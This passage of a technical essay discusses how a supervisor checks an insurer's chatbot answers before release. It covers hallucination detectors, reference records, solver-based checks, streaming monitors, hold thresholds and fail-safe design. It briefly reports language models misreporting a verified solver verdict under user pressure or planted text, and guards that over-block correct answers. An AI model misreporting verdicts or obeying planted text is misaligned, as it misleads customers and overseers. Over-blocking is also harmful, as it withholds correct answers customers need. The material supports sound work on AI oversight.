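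A detector's score also depends on how the benchmark marks errors. Belikova and Rykov show that the same prediction of where an error lies can score anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the benchmark marks characters, words, names or sentences and which formula it uses. They conclude that a score describes the detector and the benchmark together. An insurer comparing two suppliers should therefore run both products on the same sample of its own chatbot's answers.

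### When errors are rare

In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), 80.8% of the answers that a detector flagged contained an error. That share was easier to achieve because errors were common in the test, occurring in 34.9% of all answers. The detector still missed 203 faulty answers, which were therefore not passed to the repair program.

Flags are much less reliable when errors are rare. Two experts working for Lin and colleagues read 1,161 real peer reviews, without help from any detector, and found 20 that contained fabrications. The researchers then ran several detectors on the same reviews:

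| Detector | Fabrications found | False alarms | Flags in total | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, trained on planted errors | 20 of 20 | 252 of 1,141 (22.1%) | 272 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with instructions only | 17 of 20 | 3 of 1,141 (0.3%) | 20 | 85% |

The trained detector found everything, but 93% of its flags were wrong. On a test in which about half the reviews contained a planted error, 87% of the flags from a Qwen3-32B detector with the same training had been right. Most of the difference comes from the number of good reviews available to trigger false alarms. If b is the share of texts with an error, r the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of good texts that it flags, then:

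share of flags that are right = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

When b is small, the false alarms in the second term of the denominator soon outnumber the real errors. Lin and colleagues suggest using the trained detector as a first filter and having a person or a stronger model examine the 272 reviews it selects. The catch rates are uncertain because there were only 20 fabrications to find. By a standard calculation, the true rate for Claude Opus 4.7 could be between about 62% and 97%.

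Suppose the insurer's chatbot answers 200,000 questions a year and gets 1% of them wrong. A detector with the trained model's rates would catch all 2,000 errors but also flag about 43,800 correct answers. One with Claude Opus 4.7's rates would catch 1,700 errors and flag about 600 correct answers, but 300 wrong answers would reach customers. The limits suggested earlier for the insurer were that at most 1 in 1,000 released answers should be wrong and at most 2 in 100 correct answers should be held. If the supervisor held every flagged answer, neither detector would meet both limits. The first would hold 22 in every 100 correct answers, and about 1.5 in every 1,000 answers released under the second would be wrong. Moving a detector's threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, so the insurer has to decide which does more harm.

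### What a perfect check would still miss

Even a detector that always judged correctly whether a passage supports a claim would approve a deadline from an outdated policy, so the usefulness of any such check is limited by how well its sources are chosen and kept up to date. The detector would also approve an answer that omits the exclusion for empty houses, because the source supports each sentence the answer does contain.

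Emphasis can mislead in the same way. The chatbot might spend three sentences on the hotel bills that the insurer will pay, then mention in half a sentence at the end that the customer must pay the first $1,000 of the repair. The policy document supports every claim, but a customer who skims the answer will expect a smaller bill. To catch this, a supervisor would have to compare how prominent each point is with how much it matters to the customer, and the policy document does not rank its clauses by that importance.

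Răduță and colleagues concede that when a claim has no source to check, HALO has to rely on the judge's opinion or decline to answer, both of which give weaker guarantees. Treating every unsupported claim as false would be a mistake, because the insurer's documents do not contain everything a customer needs to know. They may not cover closing the main water valve, which could be the most useful advice in the answer for someone with a burst pipe.

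## The records a supervisor checks against

Yeomans requires a supervisor's record to be kept separate from the model's output. This stops the chatbot from supplying the evidence for its own answer, but the record can still be wrong or incomplete. A supervisor can draw on four kinds of record, each with its own weaknesses.

| Record | Coverage | How it goes out of date | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
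| Approved company documents | The company's own products and rules | Staff change a term and leave an old file in use | The company's document owners |
| Public register | One kind of item, such as court decisions, often with gaps | New items arrive late, and old ones lose their force | The register's operator |
| Knowledge graph | Facts on many subjects, mostly well-known ones | The world changes and nobody edits the entry | Volunteers or paid editors |
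| Formal rules | Only what somebody has translated into logic | The source document changes | Subject experts, who must retest the rules |

The insurer should start with its policy document, because that document sets the 14-day deadline. It isn't an authority on how water damages a ceiling, so whoever approves a document for the supervisor should also specify which questions it settles.

### Public registers

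The Free Law Project, a US nonprofit, runs a lookup service for court citations. A program sends it a block of text, and the service extracts each citation and searches for it in the CourtListener database. The database had nearly ten million citations when the service opened (Free Law Project, 2024), and Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* now gives the figure as 18.1 million. The service does not look up statutes or law journals.

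"Not found" can mean that the case doesn't exist or that the database lacks it. For LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025), a journalist tested a citation checker built on CourtListener. The checker returned the same message for cases the journalist had made up and for real cases whose only citation was a number from Westlaw, a subscription service.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested language models on a set of citations that included 129 genuine ones the lookup could not find. Qwen3.5-27B flagged 85 of these (65.9%) as fabricated. GPT-5 flagged 31 (24.0%), confirmed 24 through other sources and left 60 undecided. A supervisor should treat a citation with no entry as unconfirmed unless the register is close to complete. CanLII, Canada's free register, is generally close to complete for cases decided after 2001.

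A register also confirms only some facts about an item. The researchers' summary, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, reports that GPT-5 with search tools caught every non-existent citation but only 18.2% of wrong page references, because free databases often lack the official page numbers. CourtListener doesn't show whether a decision is still good law, though commercial products do. Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026) describes one that Filevine launched that year, which lets a lawyer highlight a passage and see whether later courts have undercut it.

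### Knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph stores facts as three-part statements, such as "Ottawa, capital of, Canada". The best-known public one is Wikidata, which volunteers edit. Graciotti, Lazzari and colleagues note in *Lost and Found* (2025) that such graphs favour whatever is popular on the web and under-represent lesser-known people and things. Language models are also most likely to be wrong about obscure facts, so a public graph has the weakest coverage of the facts a supervisor most needs to check.

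Matching a sentence to the graph takes some understanding of language. Upadhyay, Erickson and McGuinness (2026), in *Evidence Grounding vs. Memorization*, compared methods on a collection of 108,675 claims. A method using 29 hand-designed features of the graph was right 66.54% of the time, compared with 92.68% for a small language model trained to read the relevant part of the graph. A supervisor that uses a graph may therefore still depend on a language model to interpret the claim.

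### Rules a computer can reason over

The fourth kind of record is a set of logical rules translated from a document, so that a program can work out what follows from them. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells this as Automated Reasoning checks. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, explains how it works, using an invented park's admission prices as an example.

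1. Translate the document. A language model turns the text into variables and rules. "The admission fee in the low season is 75% of the regular admission fee" becomes "if isLowSeason, then admissionFee = 0.75 × baseFee". Staff can then review and test the rules.

2. Translate the answer. A visitor over 65 with $35.40 asks about entry in the low season, and the chatbot answers that this is not enough. Three language-model translations each turn the exchange into premises P (senior, low season, $35.40) and a conclusion C (no entry). By default, the check continues only if all three agree in meaning.

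3. Decide. A solver, a program that finds out whether any set of values can satisfy a group of formulas, tests P and C against the rules M. The answer is valid if M and P together imply C, and invalid if they imply that C is false. If they imply neither, the result is "satisfiable", meaning that C may or may not be true. If M contradicts P, the result is "impossible".

4. Translate the verdict back. The system returns the rules that settled the matter or, for "satisfiable", one case in which the answer is right and one in which it is wrong.

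The chatbot's answer about the park is only satisfiable, because it depends on whether the visitor buys credits. The low-season price is $37.50. A 40% senior discount, a $10 processing fee and 10% tax bring the total to $35.75, which is too much. Spending $9 on credits worth $15 caps the discount at 25% but lowers the total to $35.34. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, both since replaced, accepted the chatbot's answer.

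A solver is more useful when clauses interact than for comparing 30 days with 14, which the insurer can do without one. If the rules include the exclusion for empty houses and the customer hasn't said whether anyone was living there, the solver would label "The policy covers your burst pipe" as satisfiable and give an empty house as the counterexample. A check of each sentence against a supporting passage would miss the omitted exclusion.

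### What the 99% figure measures

AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) announced the service's general release, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the 99% claim. The closest published measurement is what An and colleagues call soundness:

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions)

In the main test, the system made 10 wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions, so 99.4% of its decisions were not wrong approvals. A system that approved nothing would score 100% on this measure. This one approved only 14.9% of the correct answers, and its accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%. A panel of three language-model judges, which approved an answer only when all three agreed, approved 32.4% of the correct answers but made 30 wrong approvals.

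An and colleagues defend the trade-off by arguing that a wrong approval does more harm than a referral to a person. That may be true for a bank quoting an interest rate. But if the insurer's supervisor held every answer the check didn't approve, it would hold about 85 of every 100 correct answers, far above the limit of 2 suggested earlier.

Those rules came straight from the language model, and human review improves them. For Ryanair's refund policy, several hours of review raised the share of correct answers that were approved from 25.0% to 45.5% and cut wrong approvals from two to none. The test had only 62 items, though, and the reviewers had access to about two-thirds of them while they worked.

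An approval also covers only what the rules have variables for. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims they can hand in homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the check may find the claim valid.

### The narration gap

A language model that explains a solver's verdict to a customer can misreport it. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, tested this with five small open models and simple logic problems whose verdicts had passed an independent check. Under neutral wording, the models reversed the verdict in 4 of 240 cases, all from Llama-3.1-8B. In a separate test with pressure from the user, Llama contradicted the verified verdict 62% of the time and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B never did. Planted text could make every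 model tested reverse a verdict.

The remedy is for ordinary code, rather than the model, to state the conclusion. A fixed rule ρ converts the solver's verdict v into an answer, and the code shows the customer ρ(v) whatever the model wrote. Huang and Deng prove that this conclusion is always correct if the solver is sound and the translation into logic was faithful.

The second condition is harder to meet. Suppose the policy gives customers 14 days from discovering the damage, but the translated rule counts from the day the pipe burst. If a customer was away that day, the solver would correctly apply the wrong rule, and the code would accurately report the solver's result, which is the wrong date. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, call such a result a "confidently wrong certificate" and consider it worse than no certificate,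 because it passes scrutiny that a bare prediction would fail.

Comparing several translations catches some of these mistakes. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a system that checks whether each requirement translates consistently before using it, because a model may choose one of several readings with no sign that it has done so. But language models often make the same mistakes, so three matching translations can all be wrong, and someone who knows the policy still has to read the rules.

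### Which claims can become formulas

According to Kekatos and colleagues, researchers have had the most success with claims that fit a knowledge graph or involve counting, comparing or calculating. One system in their survey, VeriFin, uses a solver to check financial claims against companies' filed data. It accepted none of 600 false claims, while the comparison methods accepted between 6 and 92. Like AWS's 99%, this result doesn't show how many true claims VeriFin rejected.

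Claims that depend on time are harder to check. "Unemployment is falling" is neither true nor false until someone chooses a period and a version of the statistics, and the survey found no accepted way to write down that choice. These methods can't identify claims that are true but misleading, because logic doesn't capture what readers will infer beyond what a sentence implies.

Computer-checked mathematics is the best case. Its definitions are exact, and An and colleagues note that translation projects in mathematics usually start from a theory that people have already formalized, so only the new problem needs translating. Huang and Deng point out that even there, the checked proof guarantees the theorem but not a model's explanation of it.

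The deadline and the coverage in the burst-pipe answer could be written as formulas, as could a rule that the chatbot may not promise payments. Nobody has a complete set of rules for when a wet ceiling is safe, so the claim "No professional needs to look at the damage" could not be. AWS warns that automated reasoning can't handle ambiguous situations and doesn't suit subjective decisions that need human judgment.

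### Conflicting, outdated and disputed entries

Ryanair's policy rules out refunds for anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated, but later allows them in special cases, such as when the airline denied the passenger boarding. The automatic translation turned both statements into rules without making the second an exception to the first. When An and colleagues asked about a passenger denied boarding, the system returned "impossible" and identified the two conflicting rules. Contradictory statements logically imply everything, so without this check the solver could have approved any answer about that passenger.

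A solver can find a conflict between two rules but can't decide which should prevail. If the insurer's website gives 30 days and the contract gives 14, somebody must have decided in advance that the contract takes priority. The supervisor should also report the conflict, since customers can read the website.

Outdated entries are harder to notice because nothing contradicts them. During Joe Biden's presidency, the GDELT Project found that Wikidata still listed the Arabic for "American president" as another name for Donald Trump. An entry like this needs dates because it can become accurate again, as this one would have when Trump returned to office in 2025.

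The newest version isn't always the right one either. If the insurer extends its deadline to 21 days for new contracts, existing customers may still have 14. So each entry needs to include the period and contracts it applies to and the date somebody added it. AWS's service saves fixed versions of a set of rules and lets staff rerun saved tests after a change.

When the meaning of a word is disputed, such as "sudden" in "sudden leaks", the record should store who holds each interpretation, so that the supervisor can distinguish a view attributed to someone from one presented as settled.

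### A record that learns

Yeomans also wants the supervisor to learn continuously, but it may then store its own mistakes. Suppose it wrongly approves "30 days" and adds the claim to its record. The next time the chatbot writes "30 days", the supervisor finds a matching entry and approves it again, and each approval makes the entry look better established. If the supervisor stored 10,000 approved claims a month and 3 in 1,000 were wrong, it would have about 360 false entries after a year.

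The simplest protection is never to count a past approval as evidence. The supervisor can record where it found an answer, but it must open the source again each time.

Automatic updating from outside sources is safer, though still imperfect. *AutoVU-KG* describes a language model with web search that finds and replaces outdated facts in a knowledge graph. On one set of Wikidata facts, the system cut the number of outdated entries by up to 60%. Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello write in *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation* that checking every fact in a large graph by hand is too expensive. They use language models' predictions to group facts for sampling, without relying on those predictions to be correct.

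### Who may correct an entry

Who can correct an entry depends on the record. Anyone can edit most of Wikidata, which makes corrections quick but lets in new errors. The insurer can't edit a public register, so it has to report a mistake to the register's operator and keep its own note until the operator responds. For company documents, the chatbot and the supervisor should only be able to propose changes, and the person responsible for the policy wording should approve each one. That person may not be able to read formal logic. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) describes links from each generated rule to the original text, which make it possible to review changes without that skill.

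Customers also need a way to challenge an entry, because the insurer has little reason to look for mistakes that save it money. Professional fact-checkers work under published corrections policies, and Kekatos and colleagues report that fact-checkers revise verdicts by hand dozens of times a year. None of the 121 works in the survey formally specifies how to correct a published verdict. The closest theory, belief revision, describes how to change a set of beliefs when new information contradicts it, and one version allows rejecting information that isn't credible enough.

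Changing the entry doesn't help customers who have already received the wrong deadline. If the supervisor records the entry and version it used for each answer, the insurer can find those customers and write to them while they still have time to claim.

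## When and how to hold back an answer

Most chatbots display their words as they generate them, so a customer can read "You have 30 days to file" while the supervisor is still looking up the clause. The release boundary is the moment when text reaches the reader. After that, the supervisor can only send a correction, which the customer may never read. To hold anything back, the supervisor needs a buffer that keeps the text until the check has finished.

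### How much text to buffer

The simplest buffer holds the whole answer. This lets the supervisor check every claim in context, but the customer sees nothing until the model has finished writing.

A smaller buffer holds about a sentence at a time. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, describe a guard that checks one chunk of text while the language model writes the next, so the display runs one chunk behind. The average answer in their tests had 160 tokens (words or parts of words) in 16 chunks, and each check took 36 milliseconds. They then simulated the delay at several writing speeds. For a model that writes 40 tokens a second, their figures give these waits:

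| Buffer | First words appear after | Delay that checking adds in total |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer, with one check at the end | 4.0 seconds | 36 milliseconds |
| One chunk, and the model pauses during each check | 0.3 seconds | 576 milliseconds |
| One chunk, and the model keeps writing | 0.3 seconds | 36 milliseconds |

At 320 tokens a second, the model writes each chunk slightly faster than the guard can check it, and the delay in the last row grows to 102.5 milliseconds.

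A guard can also check after every token, which means 160 decisions for the same answer instead of 16. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes such a monitor, which runs alongside the model and stops it midway. The guard has to be fast, so *Predict, Don't React* (2026) compares its guard's decision time with the time the model takes to write one token. The guard also has to judge fragments. "You have 30" seems harmless until the next words arrive, and by then the number may already be on the user's screen.

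Yu and colleagues report mixed evidence for their claim that token-level checks cause frequent false alarms. The token-level version of one guard, Qwen3Guard, wrongly flagged fewer safe answers than the whole-answer version on all five test sets, but it also caught fewer of the harmful answers within two sentences.

All these guards look for harmful content, which they can usually recognise from the conversation alone. Checking a deadline takes longer because the supervisor must first find the right clause. If that takes a second and the supervisor checks all the answer's claims at once, the insurer's customer would wait about five seconds for a whole answer, which seems acceptable for a question about an insurance claim. Holding back the whole answer also lets the supervisor check whether "The policy covers burst pipes" is followed by the exclusion for empty houses, whereas a sentence-level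 check would release that sentence before the rest was written.

### A phrase policy at the release boundary

Even a simple ban on certain words is tricky to enforce on streaming text. Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, studies policies that block an answer once two patterns have both appeared in it. The paper's example bans the whole words "color" and "shape" from appearing together, and the text arrives in four chunks:

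| New chunk | Text so far | Is "color" there? | Is "shape" there? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "color" | color | Yes, provisionally | No | Release |
| "s" and a space | colors | No | No | Release |
| "color" and a space | colors color | Yes, permanently | No | Release |
| "shape" | colors color shape | Yes, permanently | Yes, provisionally | Withhold "shape" |

After the first chunk, "color" looks like a complete word, but the next letter turns it into "colors", which the policy allows. A monitor that recorded the early match as permanent would later block a harmless text about "colors" and "shape", while one that rescanned only the last few characters could miss the beginning of a long pattern. Frost's monitor stores every partial match, separates provisional matches from permanent ones, and checks each chunk before releasing it. It withholds "shape", even though the next letter might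 have made it "shapes", because it can check only the text it has received.

Frost proves that this monitor always makes the same decision as one that rescans the entire text after every chunk, however the network divides the text. In 101,653 tests of the production policy and 100,345 of a public sample policy, their decisions never differed. On a text of 16,384 characters in chunks of 64, the new monitor took 30.2 milliseconds and rescanning took 96.6 milliseconds. With chunks of 512 characters, rescanning was faster, taking 12.4 milliseconds compared with 29.4 for the new monitor. Frost is the founder and chief technology officer of HEOSSI, the company whose product uses the monitor.

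A monitor can follow a phrase policy exactly and still let unsafe answers through or block harmless ones. If the insurer bans "pay" and "today" from appearing together, the monitor would withhold "today" from "We will pay the plumber today", but "We will pay the plumber" would already be on the screen, and the chatbot has no authority to promise that either. The monitor would also block "We cannot pay anyone today", which promises nothing. Frost claims only that the monitor follows its policy exactly, and describes the policy as a small backstop that can miss paraphrases.

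### What a monitor can enforce

Which rules a monitor can enforce depends on what it can do when it detects a problem. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers monitors that watch a program step by step and can only stop it. Such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose every violation happens at a definite point and cannot be repaired afterwards. "Never display a full account number" is a safety property, because once the number is on the screen, no later sentence can undo the violation.

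The rule "Every deadline must be followed by its clause number" is not a safety property, because later text can repair a violation. An answer that says "You have 14 days to file" breaks the rule until the next sentence adds "See clause 8". A monitor that can only stop the text has no good option after the first sentence. If it stops the answer there, it may cut off the clause number, and if it lets the answer continue, the chatbot may never give one.

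A monitor with a buffer can hold back part of an answer until a required later part arrives. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analyses "edit automata", which can suppress an action and insert it later. If a customer should see a deadline only with its clause number, such a monitor keeps the deadline in the buffer until the clause number arrives, then releases both. If the answer ends without a clause number, the customer never sees the deadline.

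Ligatti and colleagues require a monitor to be sound, meaning that everything it releases obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it passes on unchanged anything that already obeyed the rule. A supervisor that blocks every answer is sound but not transparent. They prove that edit automata can meet both requirements for every safety property that a program can check, provided the rule permits an empty output. Edit automata can also meet both for many other rules, including some liveness properties (rules that any unfinished text could still satisfy), such as the clause-number rule.

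Endless text is still a problem. If a chatbot always states a new deadline before giving the clause for the previous one, every deadline eventually gets its clause, but they never all have one at the same time, so the monitor can never safely empty its buffer. For text that always ends, Ligatti and colleagues had already shown that edit automata can enforce any rule of this kind that a program can decide. This is a theoretical argument for buffering the whole answer, although a monitor still can't enforce a rule against all false statements, because no program can decide it.

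Buffering also fails when the next step depends on the outside world. If the chatbot asks "Is water still coming through the ceiling?", the supervisor can't wait for the reply before releasing the question. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an email that a monitor cannot pretend to have sent. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) examines a stricter case, a gate that must immediately allow or block each irreversible action. Such a gate cannot enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it cannot take the payment back if no confirmation comes. So if the insurer lets its chatbot start payments, the payment system should hold each one until the confirmation exists.

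### The threshold for holding an answer

A check rarely proves that an answer is wrong. It usually gives a probability, and the supervisor must decide how much risk to accept. Let p be the probability that the answer is bad, Ch the cost of holding a good answer and Cr the cost of releasing a bad one. Releasing costs p × Cr on average and holding costs (1 − p) × Ch, so the supervisor should hold the answer when

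p × Cr > (1 − p) × Ch, which is the same as p > Ch / (Ch + Cr).

Some invented figures show how the insurer could estimate the costs. If a quarter of customers call after an answer is held, and each call costs $8, Ch is $2. If one in 100 customers who read a wrong deadline loses a claim worth $5,000, Cr is $50. The threshold is then 2/52, or 3.8%, so the supervisor should hold even an answer that is 96% likely to be right. For a clumsy summary that costs $1, the threshold would be 67%, and for an unauthorised promise that costs $400, it would be 0.5%.

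The result depends heavily on whose costs the insurer counts. A customer who misses the deadline loses $5,000, but the insurer saves the same amount. If the insurer counted only its own money, it would have little reason to hold back an answer that gives the wrong deadline, so Cr has to include the customer's loss.

The formula also assumes that holding a bad answer costs nothing, but that customer may phone too. If a hold costs $2 either way, the supervisor should hold when p is above 2/50, or 4%. C. K. Chow analysed this "reject option" in 1970 for programs that sort items into categories. Such a program normally chooses the most likely category, but it should decline to choose when the probability of an error is greater than the cost of declining divided by the cost of an error.

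Holding an answer can change the rest of the conversation, so Ray adds a term for later costs. If those costs average $1 more after a hold than after a release, the insurer's threshold rises from 3.8% to 5.8%.

The insurer can use the same costs to choose a detector. If the two detectors from Lin and colleagues' peer-review test were applied to its 200,000 answers a year, the one that catches every error would also hold some 43,800 correct answers, at a cost of $87,600. That is only slightly less than the $100,000 cost of releasing all 2,000 errors. The more selective detector would miss 300 errors and hold 600 correct answers, for a total of $16,200, which makes it much the better choice at these costs.

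### Errors against coverage

The threshold works only if p matches how often answers are actually bad. If a detector assigns a 3% risk to a set of answers and 9% of them are bad, the supervisor will release many answers that it should hold. Even when the probabilities are accurate, reducing errors lowers coverage, the share of cases that the system decides or answers.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses this trade-off to make language-model judges more reliable. The judges predict which of two texts people would prefer. A cheap model judges first. If its confidence is too low, a stronger model takes over, and if the strongest model is also unsure, the system gives no verdict.

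Asking a model to state its confidence worked badly. When GPT-4-turbo judged one set of chatbot answers, its stated confidence differed from its rate of agreement with people by about 21 percentage points on average. Jung and colleagues instead prompted each judge model five times, each time with five examples of one person's choices, and used the agreement among these simulated people as the measure of confidence. This reduced the gap to under 10 points.

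They then set each confidence threshold using 500 comparisons that people had already judged. They started with the strictest threshold and lowered it step by step as long as a cautious estimate of the error rate stayed within the target. For example, if a judge disagrees with people on 5 of 100 comparisons, the cautious estimate is about 9%, which would satisfy a 10% target. On a set of summaries with a target of 90% agreement, the system gave a verdict on 55.7% of the comparisons. It met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random trials, while GPT-4 on its own, judging every comparison, never met it.

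The guarantee covers agreement with the majority of people, not truth. If most people would accept "30 days" as a normal deadline, a judge that accepts it would count as correct. The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the 500 used to set the thresholds, and it doesn't cover cases the system leaves undecided.

### Deleting uncertain claims

A supervisor can also remove doubtful claims and release the rest. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, show how to do this with a limit on the error rate. "Conformal" methods use past examples with known results to set a threshold for new cases. This one has four steps:

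1. Collect n example questions with reliable answers. Let the model answer them, split its answers into claims and give each claim a confidence score.
2. For each answer, find the lowest cut-off at which all the remaining claims are correct and stay correct at every stricter cut-off.
3. Sort these n cut-offs from lowest to highest. If α is the acceptable failure rate, take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 examples and a failure rate of 10%, this is the 90th.
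4. In each new answer, delete every claim that scores below this cut-off.

The proof assumes that the new question is exchangeable with the examples, meaning that their order carries no information. The cut-off the new answer needs is then equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places among the example cut-offs. It has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th example cut-off, in which case everything left in the answer is correct.

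Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4. It raised the share of fully correct answers from 30% to 80% for short biographies and from 75% to 95% for mathematics problems, while keeping most of the claims. But someone must first label the example claims correctly, and the guarantee holds only on average, so the error rate can still be high for customers with an unusual type of policy.

An empty answer also counts as correct under the guarantee. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) applied the method to questions that a system answers through several rounds of searching. With a 95% target, 95.8% to 97.2% of answers contained no unsupported claim, up from 55.6% to 76.0% before filtering. However, only 4.4% to 31.1% of the claims survived, and only 9.7% to 51.4% of the answers had any content left.

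In the case where only 9.7% of the answers had any content, at least 2.8% of all answers still contained an unsupported claim. So at least 29% of the answers a reader would see were faulty, even though the method met its 95% target. The experiment was small and used older models. With only 30 examples, the formula for a 95% target picks the highest of the 30 cut-offs, so a single difficult question determines how much the filter deletes from every answer. The same model wrote the answers and labelled the claims, so it may have labelled some of its own mistakes as supported.

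Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that the guarantee can fail when the examples differ from the live answers. When they set the cut-off with claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from a small Qwen model, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. The same happened when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough of these false claims to the examples fixed the problem but left more answers empty. An insurer that used this method would need new examples whenever it changed its chatbot, its policy wording or the kind of customers it served.

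Setting a threshold with too few forbidden examples can also force a supervisor to block everything. Ray tested 23 models as judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of them forbidden, and used about half of the instructions to set each threshold. To guarantee that a judge missed at most 5% of the forbidden instructions, Ray had to set every threshold so that it blocked all instructions. The sample size alone explains this result, although Ray treats it as a possible outcome of such guarantees. A 5% guarantee of this kind needs at least 19 forbidden examples, and half of 35 is only 17 or 18.

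### Choosing a response

A supervisor has more options than releasing or holding the whole answer. Applied to the burst-pipe case, each suits a different kind of problem:

| Response | Where the insurer could use it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Release | "The policy covers burst pipes", with the exclusion for empty houses | The check may have missed something |
| Warn | Disputed wording, such as "sudden" leaks | Customers may ignore the warning |
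| Delete a claim | The promise to pay the plumber today | The answer may lose something the customer needs |
| Regenerate | A draft that misread the policy | A new draft may contain an error that passes the check |
| Refuse | A request the chatbot has no authority to handle | The customer may give up |
| Pass to a person | Whether the damaged ceiling is safe | The reply may come too late |

The supervisor has already found the correct deadline in the policy, so ordinary code should insert it into a fixed sentence that replaces the wrong one: "Your policy gives you 14 days to file a claim." A warning would leave the incorrect "30 days" on the screen, and deleting the sentence would leave the customer with no deadline. An edit automaton can insert text in this way, so no language model has to rewrite anything.

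Regenerating an answer until it passes the check can make the customer more likely to receive a wrong one. Suppose the chatbot gets a difficult question wrong in 90% of its drafts, and the check accepts 10% of wrong drafts and 98% of correct ones. With a single draft, the customer would receive a wrong answer 9% of the time and no answer about 81% of the time. If the chatbot kept trying until a draft passed, and each attempt were independent, the customer would receive a wrong answer 48% of the time. The insurer should therefore allow at most one new draft, give the model the relevant clause before it writes that draft, and hold the answer if the draft also fails.

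Whichever response it chooses, the supervisor needs the evidence when it decides whether to release that response. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) describes a system for small language models that makes separate decisions about accepting a question, choosing how to handle it, finding evidence and releasing the answer. When the release check no longer received the evidence, the accuracy of its decisions fell from 96.0% to 69.5%.

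After these changes, the customer would read that the policy covers burst pipes unless the house was empty, and that the deadline is 14 days. They would also read that only a claims handler can approve payment to the plumber, and that somebody will call about the ceiling. The supervisor could show all this immediately, because only the question about the ceiling has to wait for a person.

### When silence causes harm

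Holding back an answer is safe only if the reader can wait. Water may be running through a customer's ceiling while the supervisor holds back the advice to close the main valve. The danger is greater when somebody describes chest pain, has taken too many tablets or writes about suicide. That person may take a long silence as a sign that nothing is wrong, or leave the conversation.

Stopping the chatbot cannot keep a user from waiting too long for an answer. Schneider considers the rule that nobody may be denied a service for more than a set number of seconds. This is technically a safety property, since a wait that is too long cannot be undone. But a monitor that can only stop a program can't enforce the rule, because time keeps passing after the program stops.

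Lowering the standard for releasing urgent answers would be a mistake if the deployer can prepare a safe message in advance. Suppose that a wrong answer to an urgent medical question does 200 units of harm, silence does 100 and a prepared message with the emergency number does 10. If the draft has a 20% chance of being wrong, releasing it does 40 units of harm on average, which is less than silence but four times as much as the prepared message.

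The system should choose this message based on the user's question, before the model writes anything. Checking the rest of the answer can then take as long as necessary. Showing someone an emergency number they don't need does little harm, so the system can show the message even when an emergency is fairly unlikely. An insurer could do the same with instructions for closing a water valve. For less urgent questions, the chatbot should at least tell the customer that a check is under way, when to expect a reply and what to do in the meantime.

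### When the supervisor fails

A supervisor can crash, lose its connection to the policy documents or take too long. The deployer has to decide in advance whether the system will then "fail closed" and hold every answer, or "fail open" and release answers unchecked. The system also needs a time limit on checks, because a check that never finishes has the same effect as a crash.

The threshold rule also applies when the supervisor is unavailable, but p is then the chatbot's ordinary error rate. Suppose this affects 1,000 of the insurer's 200,000 answers a year. Failing closed would hold all 1,000, which would cost $2,000 at $2 each. Failing open would release about ten wrong answers, which would cost $500 at $50 each. If each error cost $400, as an unauthorised promise might, failing open would cost $4,000. The insurer could therefore let the chatbot answer general questions during an outage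 but use only fixed text for deadlines and payments.

This calculation assumes that the chatbot is no worse than usual during the outage. If both systems read the same document store and the store fails, the chatbot may be guessing while the supervisor can't check it. In that case failing closed is safer. The insurer should also keep a copy of every unchecked answer, so that the supervisor can check them later and staff can write to anyone who received a wrong one.

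If an outage in the middle of an answer made a new copy of Frost's monitor take over just before the fourth chunk in the example, the new copy would have no record that "color" had already appeared and would release "shape". Frost therefore has the replacement reread the text so far under the same version of the policy. The paper's verification mode runs the fast monitor and the full rescan side by side and fails closed if they disagree.

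### What refusals and delays cost

False alarms can be common even with good guards. Yu and colleagues report that their guard wrongly flagged an average of 7.4% of safe answers across five test sets. GPT-5.5, which had instructions but no special training for the task, flagged between 7% and 29%, depending on the test set. At 7.4%, far above the suggested limit of 2%, the insurer would hold about 14,700 correct answers a year, at a cost of roughly $29,000. Some of the test sets include harmless answers that look alarming, so the rate in ordinary insurance conversations would probably be lower.

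Blocking can also prevent useful work. Ray tested a small AI agent with and without a gate that could block its actions. The agent completed 25.4% of its tasks without a gate, 24.3% with a gate that blocked 12% of its actions, and 18.0% with one that blocked 78%. The agent also behaved differently after a block, so Ray argues that a deployer cannot predict a gate's effects from recordings of the agent running without one.

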